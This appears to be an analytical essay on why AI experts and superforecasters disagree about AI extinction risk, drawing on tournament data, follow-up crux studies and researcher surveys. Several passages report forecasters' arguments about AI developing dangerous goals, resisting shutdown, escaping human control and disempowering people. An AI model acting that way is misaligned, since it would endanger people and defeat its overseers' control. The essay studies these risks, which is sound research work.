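Timelines seem to explain about a fifth of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament, or about three fifths if we also count how soon after AGI they expect a disaster. Both figures come from a short survey the organisers ran afterwards, and an ambiguous question in that survey could make them too high. The tournament didn't ask about separate premises, so any ranking of premises based on its results is an inference.

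### How the tournament worked

The 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, of whom about 30 answered the AI risk questions as AI specialists. Over four stages, they refined their own forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

Because nobody can wait until 2100 to reward an accurate forecast, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Forecasters also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the method works for long-range ones.

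The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores were less worried about AI. In the top fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. These medians are much closer together than those of the full groups, but the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which would lower their scores whether or not they were right about AI. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

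The next table gives the main medians. Extinction here means AI reduces the population below 5,000. The AGI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| AGI, AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
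| AGI, superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Ratio | 9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Log of AGI ratio ÷ log of extinction ratio | 41% | 22% | 7% |

The last row gives a rough estimate of how much of the extinction gap the AGI forecasts could explain. That share falls from 41% to 7% as the deadline gets later, because both groups expected AGI to arrive eventually. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, since only five AI experts answered the AGI question. The calculation also assumes that AGI arriving in 2099 would leave as much time for a disaster as AGI arriving in 2040.

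In a separate question, participants estimated the date of "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and quickly learn an old video game. The median estimate was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters.

### What happens if everyone assumes AGI?

The survey after the tournament asked for the probability of extinction if AGI, or transformative AI, arrived by 2070. AGI meant AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. Transformative AI meant AI accompanied by a year in which world output was at least 15% above its previous peak. The first row of the next table comes from the tournament, but includes only people who also answered the survey.

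| Extinction from AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 | — |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 | 18% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 | 61% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 | 50% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 | 77% |

The last column measures the gap on a log scale:

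gap removed = 1 − ln(new ratio) / ln(original ratio).

If everyone assumes AGI by 2070, about a fifth of the gap disappears. If the deadline for extinction is also extended to 2200, about three fifths disappears in total. The remaining two fifths, a ratio of 2.3, comes from all other disagreements, including whether AI would be misaligned, whether it could kill nearly everyone and whether people could stop it. The survey data don't show how much each of these contributes.

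In the same survey, the median probability of AGI by 2070 was 20% among AI experts and 13% among superforecasters. That ratio of 1.5 also accounts for about a fifth of the gap, which supports the earlier estimate.

Timelines explain more of the gap if the scenario is transformative AI instead of AGI. AI experts gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2070, nearly four times the superforecasters' 3.8%, which would account for about 63% of the gap. But this scenario covers little of either group's total risk estimate. For the experts, a 15% chance multiplied by a 3% conditional risk gives 0.45%, less than a quarter of their 2% total. For the superforecasters, the share is about a sixth. The AGI scenario is the better test because it covers roughly 60% of the risk for both groups. The experts' answers on transformative AI were also incoherent, since they gave it a 15% chance by 2070 but gave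 the economic growth it implies only a 5% chance by 2100.

### Which part of the timing do they disagree about?

The longer horizon makes a large difference because the superforecasters expected the danger to develop slowly. Given AGI by 2070, they put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts put it at 6% and 7%.

Some of this is still disagreement about when AGI arrives, because "by 2070" doesn't fix a date. Suppose the experts expected AGI in 2045 and the superforecasters in 2065, and both groups expected the same small risk in every year after it arrived. By 2100 the experts would count 55 dangerous years and the superforecasters 35, a ratio of 1.6. By 2200 they would count 155 and 135, a ratio of 1.15. With these invented dates, about a third of the fall from 6 to 2.3 would come from arrival dates and the rest from the speed of events afterwards. The fifth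 could therefore be too low an estimate of what arrival dates contribute.

It could also be too high because of the survey question's wording. As Hadshar and the institute report it, the question was about the probability of "human extinction" and didn't name AI as the cause. They label the answers as AI risk, and many respondents may have understood the question that way. But Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, give the tournament's medians for extinction from *any* cause by 2100 as 6% for experts in all fields and 1% for superforecasters, the same as the answers to the question that assumed AGI. This may be a coincidence, especially as the 6% isn't limited to AI experts. If it isn't a coincidence, the ratio fell from 8.9 to 6 because the question changed, and the assumption of AGI had no effect.

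The survey data are another weakness. Only 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions, compared with 78 superforecasters, and neither group was rewarded for accuracy or asked to discuss its answers. The tournament forecasts closed before the release of ChatGPT, but most of the survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, took place after it. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. With answers this unstable, the difference between attributing 18% and, say, 30% of the gap to timelines means very little.

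### What did the teams argue about?

Hadshar and the institute also summarised the reasons teams wrote down. They describe the central disputes as whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible way to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment is further down their list. This counts slightly against the common view, though we can't tell from a list of topics how far each one moved anybody's forecast.

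The sceptics doubted that larger versions of existing models would lead to AGI, and thought it would need at least one more scientific breakthrough. They pointed out that enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil had been wrong before. One team also expected governments, hackers and criminals to attack AI systems and slow their development. Others replied that models kept reaching milestones earlier than researchers had predicted. One team thought the main difference was that some people extrapolated from the last year or two, while others looked at 75 years of AI research and its many broken promises.

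On how an AI could cause extinction, the sceptics mostly argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult. About two million people live in the Sahara, and one team put the number of people in uncontacted tribes at ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. The sceptics argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt these people down than to exterminate the world's raccoons, and that armed forces on land, at sea and in space would resist. People on the other side suggested engineered pathogens, nuclear war, self-replicating machines and weapons nobody has thought of yet. They also described disasters that would kill people without an AI having to find them, such as the removal of oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

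The argument about remote tribes explains little of the gap between the groups, though it is a good reason to give extinction a lower probability than a smaller catastrophe. The tournament also asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians by 2100 were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters, a ratio of 5.6, compared with 7.9 for extinction. On a log scale, the gap for this smaller catastrophe is about five sixths as large as the gap for extinction. The argument is also less relevant to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, since an AI could take power from people without killing them.

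Participants who argued about misalignment mostly disagreed over whether safety research would keep up with AI capabilities. Optimists noted that the field was growing and that AI systems could help with the work. Pessimists thought that capabilities were improving faster, that companies had too little reason to invest in safety, and that there might be only a few chances to get it right if progress was sudden. Some participants doubted that an AI would have any reason to attack people, since people might be useful to it or it might look for resources in space. Others usually answered that an AI maximising a reward would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

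Teams also disagreed about what people would do. Some expected governments to regulate AI successfully and thought nobody would give it control of critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Others thought people would hand over control because AI was so much more efficient, and that rapid progress would make it harder for anyone to intervene. Because expectations about human response depend partly on the speed of progress, a forecaster who changed their mind about speed would probably also change their mind about the response.

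### Who was right about AI progress?

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with what happened, including on four measures of AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Measure | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
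| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This supports the experts' shorter timelines over the superforecasters' longer ones. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, for example, where both groups were too optimistic. The more accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

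Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, so better short-range forecasts would not have settled the disagreement. Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. According to the superforecasters' survey answers, becoming certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to about 1%, still only half of what the AI experts estimated without assuming AGI.

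Forecasters later underestimated AI progress again. Benjamin Todd (2026) checked forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment yet. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about AGI and still be right about transformative AI, which the survey defined by economic growth.

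### How far do forecasters still disagree about timelines?

In 2026 the two groups have similar median dates for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups give an 80% chance. The superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts do. The groups' current disagreement about risk therefore probably doesn't come from their typical dates for AGI.

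Individuals still disagree a lot about timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers with complete answers, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel opened by calling timelines "a big crux". Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040.

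Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up AI research, possibly enough to make years of progress in months, even with the same computer chips and little new data. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect this soon. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research within a few years, and that remaining weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, will then disappear quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved his median date for the arrival of AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

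After the debate, Patel wrote that the difference between 20% and 50% wasn't huge and that both men thought society needed a serious plan. A second important crux was how well AI systems would treat people if the systems were far more numerous and capable, and whether the decent behaviour of today's systems is good evidence about that. That dispute is about alignment and what follows deployment, so agreeing on a date wouldn't resolve it.

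### Why do deadlines change the answer?

When a forecasting question has a deadline, all that matters is whether the event happens by then. Suppose two people's forecasts for AGI follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 years, and their median dates are always 20 years apart. The table shows the probability each person would give to AGI by 2070 as both medians move closer to the present.

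| Median dates | Probability by 2070 | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 and 2080 | 75% and 25% | 3 | 9 |
| 2040 and 2060 | 98% and 75% | 1.3 | 15 |
| 2030 and 2050 | 99.6% and 91% | 1.1 | 26 |

They still disagree by 20 years, but the timelines premise now barely affects the ratio between their total risks, because neither of their probabilities for that premise can exceed 100%. Their disagreement has grown when measured in odds, so ranking premises by the spread in log-odds could make timelines seem more important than before, even though they hardly matter for explaining the totals.

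Real forecasts have moved the same way. In the survey after the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 20%, so someone certain of it would have given a probability five times as high. The 2026 panel's experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 75% chance of arriving by 2065. This implies about a 60% chance by 2065, and certainty would be only 1.7 times as high. The definitions and the experts differ, but disagreement about timelines clearly can't create differences in risk estimates as large as it could in 2022.

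The tournament's figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 suggest that a later deadline has a similar effect. The opposing groups in the institute's follow-up also gave much closer estimates over 1,000 years than by 2100. But the pace of progress still matters a great deal when the deadline is near. The 2026 panel estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the slow and rapid medians, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates without either assumption.

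| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Neither assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid ÷ slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The ratio falls at first, then stays at five. If speed affected only whether AI arrived before the deadline, we would expect the ratio to keep falling as AI arrived in the slow scenario too. The experts apparently think that rapid progress also makes the outcome worse, and many of them explained that it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The rapid scenario also assumes more capable systems, so the ratio reflects more than the effect of timing.

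Among people who agree that AGI will arrive before 2070, disagreement about the date would appear mainly in their answers on the later premises, including alignment difficulty. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 may think alignment is harder because only two years remain to work on it, and may doubt that governments could respond in time. Someone who expects it in 2050 can be more hopeful about both.

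## What did opposing forecasters find when they looked for the cause of their disagreement?

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study ended almost as far apart as they began and found no single premise that explained why. Resolving their best shared near-term crux would, in expectation, close only about 5% of the gap. They nearly agreed that AI would surpass people at most cognitive work this century, but they differed by a factor of several hundred on the probability that AI would cause human extinction without anyone ordering it to. That difference supports the common view about misalignment better than the tournament did, although the extinction estimates also depend on what happens after deployment.

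### How the study worked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week study that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found them partly through Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study, and expected them to put the chance above 10%. Because the study left out people with forecasts in between, it can help explain a large disagreement but can't show how common it is.

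Critics of the tournament had suspected that its participants never properly engaged with one another. In this project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant joined a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
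|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The arguments probably caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk that spring. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because in a final survey each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself.

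The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as human extinction or a population or economy that stays below a very low threshold for at least a million years. A world where AI systems hold all the power but billions of people live on wouldn't count, though it would satisfy Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe after moving some of that probability to AI takeover.

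### What makes a question a crux?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. They judged each one by two measures. *Value of information* is how much one person should expect the answer to change their estimate. *Value of discrimination* is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

Suppose someone puts the risk at p and gives a crux event a probability of c. They would move to p₁ if the event happened and p₀ if it didn't. Then

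value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)],

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) is a measure of uncertainty that is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Dividing the result by H(p) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove. For two people with estimates p and q, the study's measure of disagreement is equivalent to

disagreement = (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q),

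and the value of discrimination is the amount by which this should fall.

The best shared crux was whether leading AI models would pass a test of autonomy by the end of 2030. The study uses the median pair of the 121 possible as its example, a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 1.13 |
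| If models pass | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 1.60 |
| If models fail | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.92 |
| Expected after the test | — | — | 21.7 points | 1.07 |

Blake gives the models a 15% chance of passing and Yael gives them 31.5%. Averaging their log-odds gives about 22%, and the last row is the average of the two outcomes weighted by that probability. The disagreement falls by about 5%, and the gap by about one percentage point.

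If the models pass, both forecasters become more worried, but Yael's estimate rises much further, so the gap widens. The expected convergence comes from the more likely outcome, in which the models fail and Yael becomes slightly less worried, rather than from either of them moving towards a compromise.

Even the expected 5% reduction in disagreement depends on averaging Yael's and Blake's odds. By Yael's probabilities, Yael's expected estimate after the test is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as now, as it must be for anyone whose forecasts are consistent. Yael should therefore expect no convergence, while Blake should expect the disagreement to shrink by about 10%. The published 5% lies between these two forecasts, so it partly reflects their disagreement about the test itself.

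### Can people disagree about a question that isn't a crux?

The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet learning the answer would not have changed the risk estimate of the median person in either group. People answering a questionnaire can likewise disagree widely about a premise even if settling it would not change their minds about the risk.

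The opposite happened with alignment, where both groups gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution by 2030. Finding one would lower the concerned group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' at 0.1%, so the sceptics' optimism doesn't depend on such a solution. These forecasts fit two explanations. The sceptics may expect ordinary training to make AI safe enough without a theoretical solution, which implies a low probability for alignment difficulty. Or they may expect people to contain misaligned systems, which implies low probabilities for the post-deployment premises.

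Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds: alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. The concerned group's other leading cruxes included the alignment solution, the autonomy test and a war between major powers. The sceptics cared more about whether technology capable of killing everyone was coming and whether AI would interfere in an election. If the groups are most unsure about different things, settling one group's questions may do little to change the other's forecasts.

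None of these questions was very informative. The concerned group's best question would remove about 2.4% of the median participant's uncertainty, and the sceptics' best about 1.2%. This is partly because people who put the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise that estimate above 1%.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two separate incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such incidents would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate.

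### How do the four causes fit the six premises?

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main causes of the disagreement, but they don't estimate how much each contributes, and they discuss only the first two at length. The table matches each cause to the nearest of Carlsmith's premises and gives the most relevant medians.

| Cause | Closest premises | Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
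| When AI far exceeds people | Timelines, incentives, disempowerment | AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| | | Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| How often AI develops dangerous goals | Alignment difficulty, high-impact failures | AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| How hard it remains to kill everyone | None directly | AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
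| How well society responds | High-impact failures, disempowerment | No direct estimate | — | — |

The first cause is much closer to disempowerment than to the timelines premise. The groups almost agree about whether AI will be able to do most cognitive work by 2100. The 405-year gap concerns when AI will have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think AI having that much power would necessarily be bad.

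The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought many important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would take longer to develop than AI that works on a computer. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Taken at face value, the medians imply that powerful AI, if it existed, would have about a 77% chance of wide deployment according to the sceptics and 95% according to the concerned group. This disagreement belongs mainly to the incentives premise, and the ratio of 1.2 between the two probabilities explains very little of the 250-fold gap between the groups' risk estimates.

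No question isolates the second cause, but the forecasts of different routes to extinction allow a rough comparison:

| Extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

All three routes require capable AI, a way to kill everyone and a failure to prevent it, but only the first two require the AI to develop dangerous goals of its own. On a log scale, the 17-fold gap for misuse is about 44% as large as the 600-fold gap for intentional extinction, which leaves up to 56% of the larger gap for disagreement about goals. This is some of the best evidence for the common view, but it probably overstates the disagreement about goals, because an AI acting for itself might be harder to stop than a person using one, and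 any disagreement about that belongs to disempowerment. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek extinction at 15%, and thought some of the other sceptics would consider that high. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, goals could account for at most a sevenfold difference between this sceptic and anyone more worried.

The sceptics' main argument about goals was that few of the huge number of goals an AI could have require killing everyone. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens without trying to exterminate them worldwide. Others argued that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that an AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values. Concerned participants replied that people might be in the way of an AI seeking the Earth's resources, even if it was not hostile to them. They also doubted that cautious systems would be enough,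 because somebody would eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, and a system kept safe by its limited abilities might be unable to stop it.

The third cause matters less for Carlsmith's argument than for this study. When the question changes from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity, the ratio between the groups' estimates falls from 250 to 32, which removes about 37% of the gap on a log scale. As in the tournament, this has little bearing on disempowerment, which doesn't require AI to kill anyone.

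The fourth cause, faith in society's response, is the hardest to measure. Sceptics expected dangers to become obvious early enough for people to respond, and one argued that very good safeguards needn't be perfect. Yet they gave most of the policy responses in the study a lower probability than the concerned group did. Mandatory testing was one example. Another was an intergovernmental safety body that included the US and China by 2030, which sceptics gave a 15% chance and the concerned group 25%. One question about AI regulation was an exception, with medians of 50% for the sceptics and 36% for the concerned group. Perhaps the sceptics generally expected less danger by then, and so less need for a response. If so, it is hard to tell how much of their optimism came from faith in society's response and how much from doubt about the threat.

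### Why do the groups nearly agree over a thousand years?

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, including some cases caused by people misusing AI.

| When at least one of the harms occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
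|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' first three figures don't sum to the fourth because medians don't have to add up.

Most of the convergence appears before the deadline changes, so timing may not be the groups' main disagreement. Including the wider harms while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between their estimates from 250 to 4.6, which removes 72% of the gap on a log scale. Then extending the period to a thousand years reduces the ratio to 1.3, for a total of 95%. Extending the period first might have shown a larger effect of timing, but the organisers didn't ask about existential catastrophe alone over a thousand years.

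The groups may also have had different harms in mind. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause the fall in life satisfaction by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. Carlsmith's premises leave out misuse, so the 30% and 40% estimates don't show that the groups nearly agreed about his argument, though they do show that these sceptics weren't complacent about AI. One said a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance.

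### Does distrust of long arguments belong to one premise?

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about complex events rarely prove correct. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

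Both groups distrusted long chains of events, but they applied this distrust in opposite directions. A concerned participant described the sceptics as listing everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned as listing everything that must go right for it to survive. If six steps are required and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six happening is 26%. The risk is then 26% if the steps lead to catastrophe, but 74% if they lead to survival. Carlsmith's questionnaire lists steps to catastrophe, and people who prefer to list steps to survival may find that their answers multiply to less than the risk they believe in.

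A general distrust of theory doesn't clearly belong to any of the six premises. A forecaster who wanted to cut the total probability by a factor of ten could divide the probability of each premise by about 1.5, and no premise would stand out. The forecaster could instead apply the whole factor to alignment difficulty or to disempowerment. The questionnaire would then show a disagreement about that premise, even though the forecaster doubted the entire argument.

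Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so anyone estimating disempowerment has to assume that the theory has already made several correct predictions. A person who doubted the theory only because it was untested should trust it more by then, and should apply that doubt mainly to alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Good Judgment's panel did nearly the reverse, giving alignment difficulty 58% and disempowerment 5%. Either those forecasters had specific reasons to think people would keep control, or they applied the same general doubt again at each step.

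If models passed the autonomy test, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The ratio between them would fall from 250 to 25, which would leave more than half of the gap on a log scale. On a ten-minute version of the same question, the sceptics' median rose only to 0.25%. A lack of real-world evidence seems to be an important reason for the sceptics' doubt, but not the only one.

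### What kinds of claim divide people in recorded debates?

A different way to look for the source of a disagreement is to analyse what people say in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, covering episodes from 2018 to 2026. The models sorted the premises into five types:

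- *Factual*: what is true now or was true in the past.
- *Forecast*: what will happen.
- *Causal*: what leads to what.
- *Definitional*: what a term means.
- *Evaluative*: what is good or bad.

On existential risk, the models compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs. They classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions, then looked for the premises where the arguments conflicted. A conflict counted as a root if it didn't depend on another one. The next table compares how common each type of premise was among the root conflicts and in the arguments.

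| Type | Share of root conflicts | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 39% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 17% |
| Definitional | 4% | 5% |

Causal claims and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the root conflicts. Many of the speakers' premises were about present facts, but a much smaller share of their disagreements was. According to Koçak and colleagues, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the 2025 journal version of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts rather than moral values.

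These types don't correspond to Carlsmith's premises. A causal claim might be about how training produces goals, which concerns alignment difficulty, or about whether people could stop a hostile system, which concerns disempowerment. One of the paper's examples compares the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. The models' analysis lists three root conflicts between them: whether capabilities would grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies when the first failure could be final. At least the last two are mainly about what happens after deployment.

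The researchers also grouped the arguments by the question they addressed. The largest group, with 64 arguments, was about whether people can engineer AI's motives and keep it under control. Another 56 were about how quickly decisive capabilities could emerge. These counts give the common view a little support, but they measure how often people raised a subject, not how much they disagreed about it. The largest group also combines alignment with control, which Carlsmith's premises separate.

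The guests of one podcast are a poor sample of expert opinion, and most of them never debated one another. The language models also had to add unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions they extracted across all AI topics. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check did not cover the later decisions about which premises conflicted and why.

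The five types also have no category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. In another example, the investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI might escape human control. The models classified one root of that conflict as factual, although the paper's discussion describes the dispute as partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence. The sceptical forecasters' distrust of theory was also a disagreement about evidence, so counting disagreements by type would spread it across several categories, much as Carlsmith's questionnaire may spread it across several premises.

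## What do surveys of AI researchers show about single premises?

Surveys of AI researchers have thousands of respondents, but they can't show which premise divides the field most, because none covers all of Carlsmith's premises and two premises have no survey question. Field's survey of 111 experts comes closest to a ranking. Its respondents disagreed most about whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI and whether AGI is too far away to worry about, and least about whether advanced AI would have drives of its own. The narrow spread on drives is slight evidence against the common view about misalignment, although it may only mean that many respondents had no firm opinion.

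### Who answered the surveys?

AI Impacts' survey of October 2023 was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. The organisers wrote to everyone whose address they could find and offered $50, and 15% of those they reached took part. Most questions went to random subsets of the respondents. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024, but Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

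The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey called LEAP, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP produced the 2026 forecasts of AGI dates, but it isn't mainly a survey of AI researchers. Of the 277 experts in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 were computer scientists. The others were economists, people working in industry and policy think tank staff.

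*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, the organisers show participants one another's answers and reasons after each round and let them revise. Of the 826 invitations the team could track, 20% led to a completed survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% responded.

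### Which premises do the questions cover?

| Premise | Nearest question | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | When could machines do every task, or every job, better and more cheaply than people? | Much more demanding than an APS system |
| Incentives | None | — |
| Alignment difficulty | How hard is it to get advanced AI to do what people want, compared with other problems in AI? | No comparison with dangerous systems that look fit to deploy |
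| High-impact failures | Will an AI-driven event kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050? | Includes accidents and attacks by people |
| Disempowerment | How likely is it that human inability to control AI will cause extinction or something similar? | Covers the whole chain of premises at once |
| Catastrophe | None | — |

The AI Impacts survey deliberately leaves incentives out of its questions about dates by having respondents consider what will be feasible and ignore whether anyone will adopt it. Its extinction questions treat "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as one outcome, so a researcher who thinks an AI-run world might be good has no way to express that.

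The question closest to high-impact failures comes from LEAP. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median forecasts of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. But the forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and neither has to involve an AI system seeking power.

### How far does wording move the dates?

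Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones that should arrive at about the same time. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

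| Wording | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, all answers combined | 2047 |
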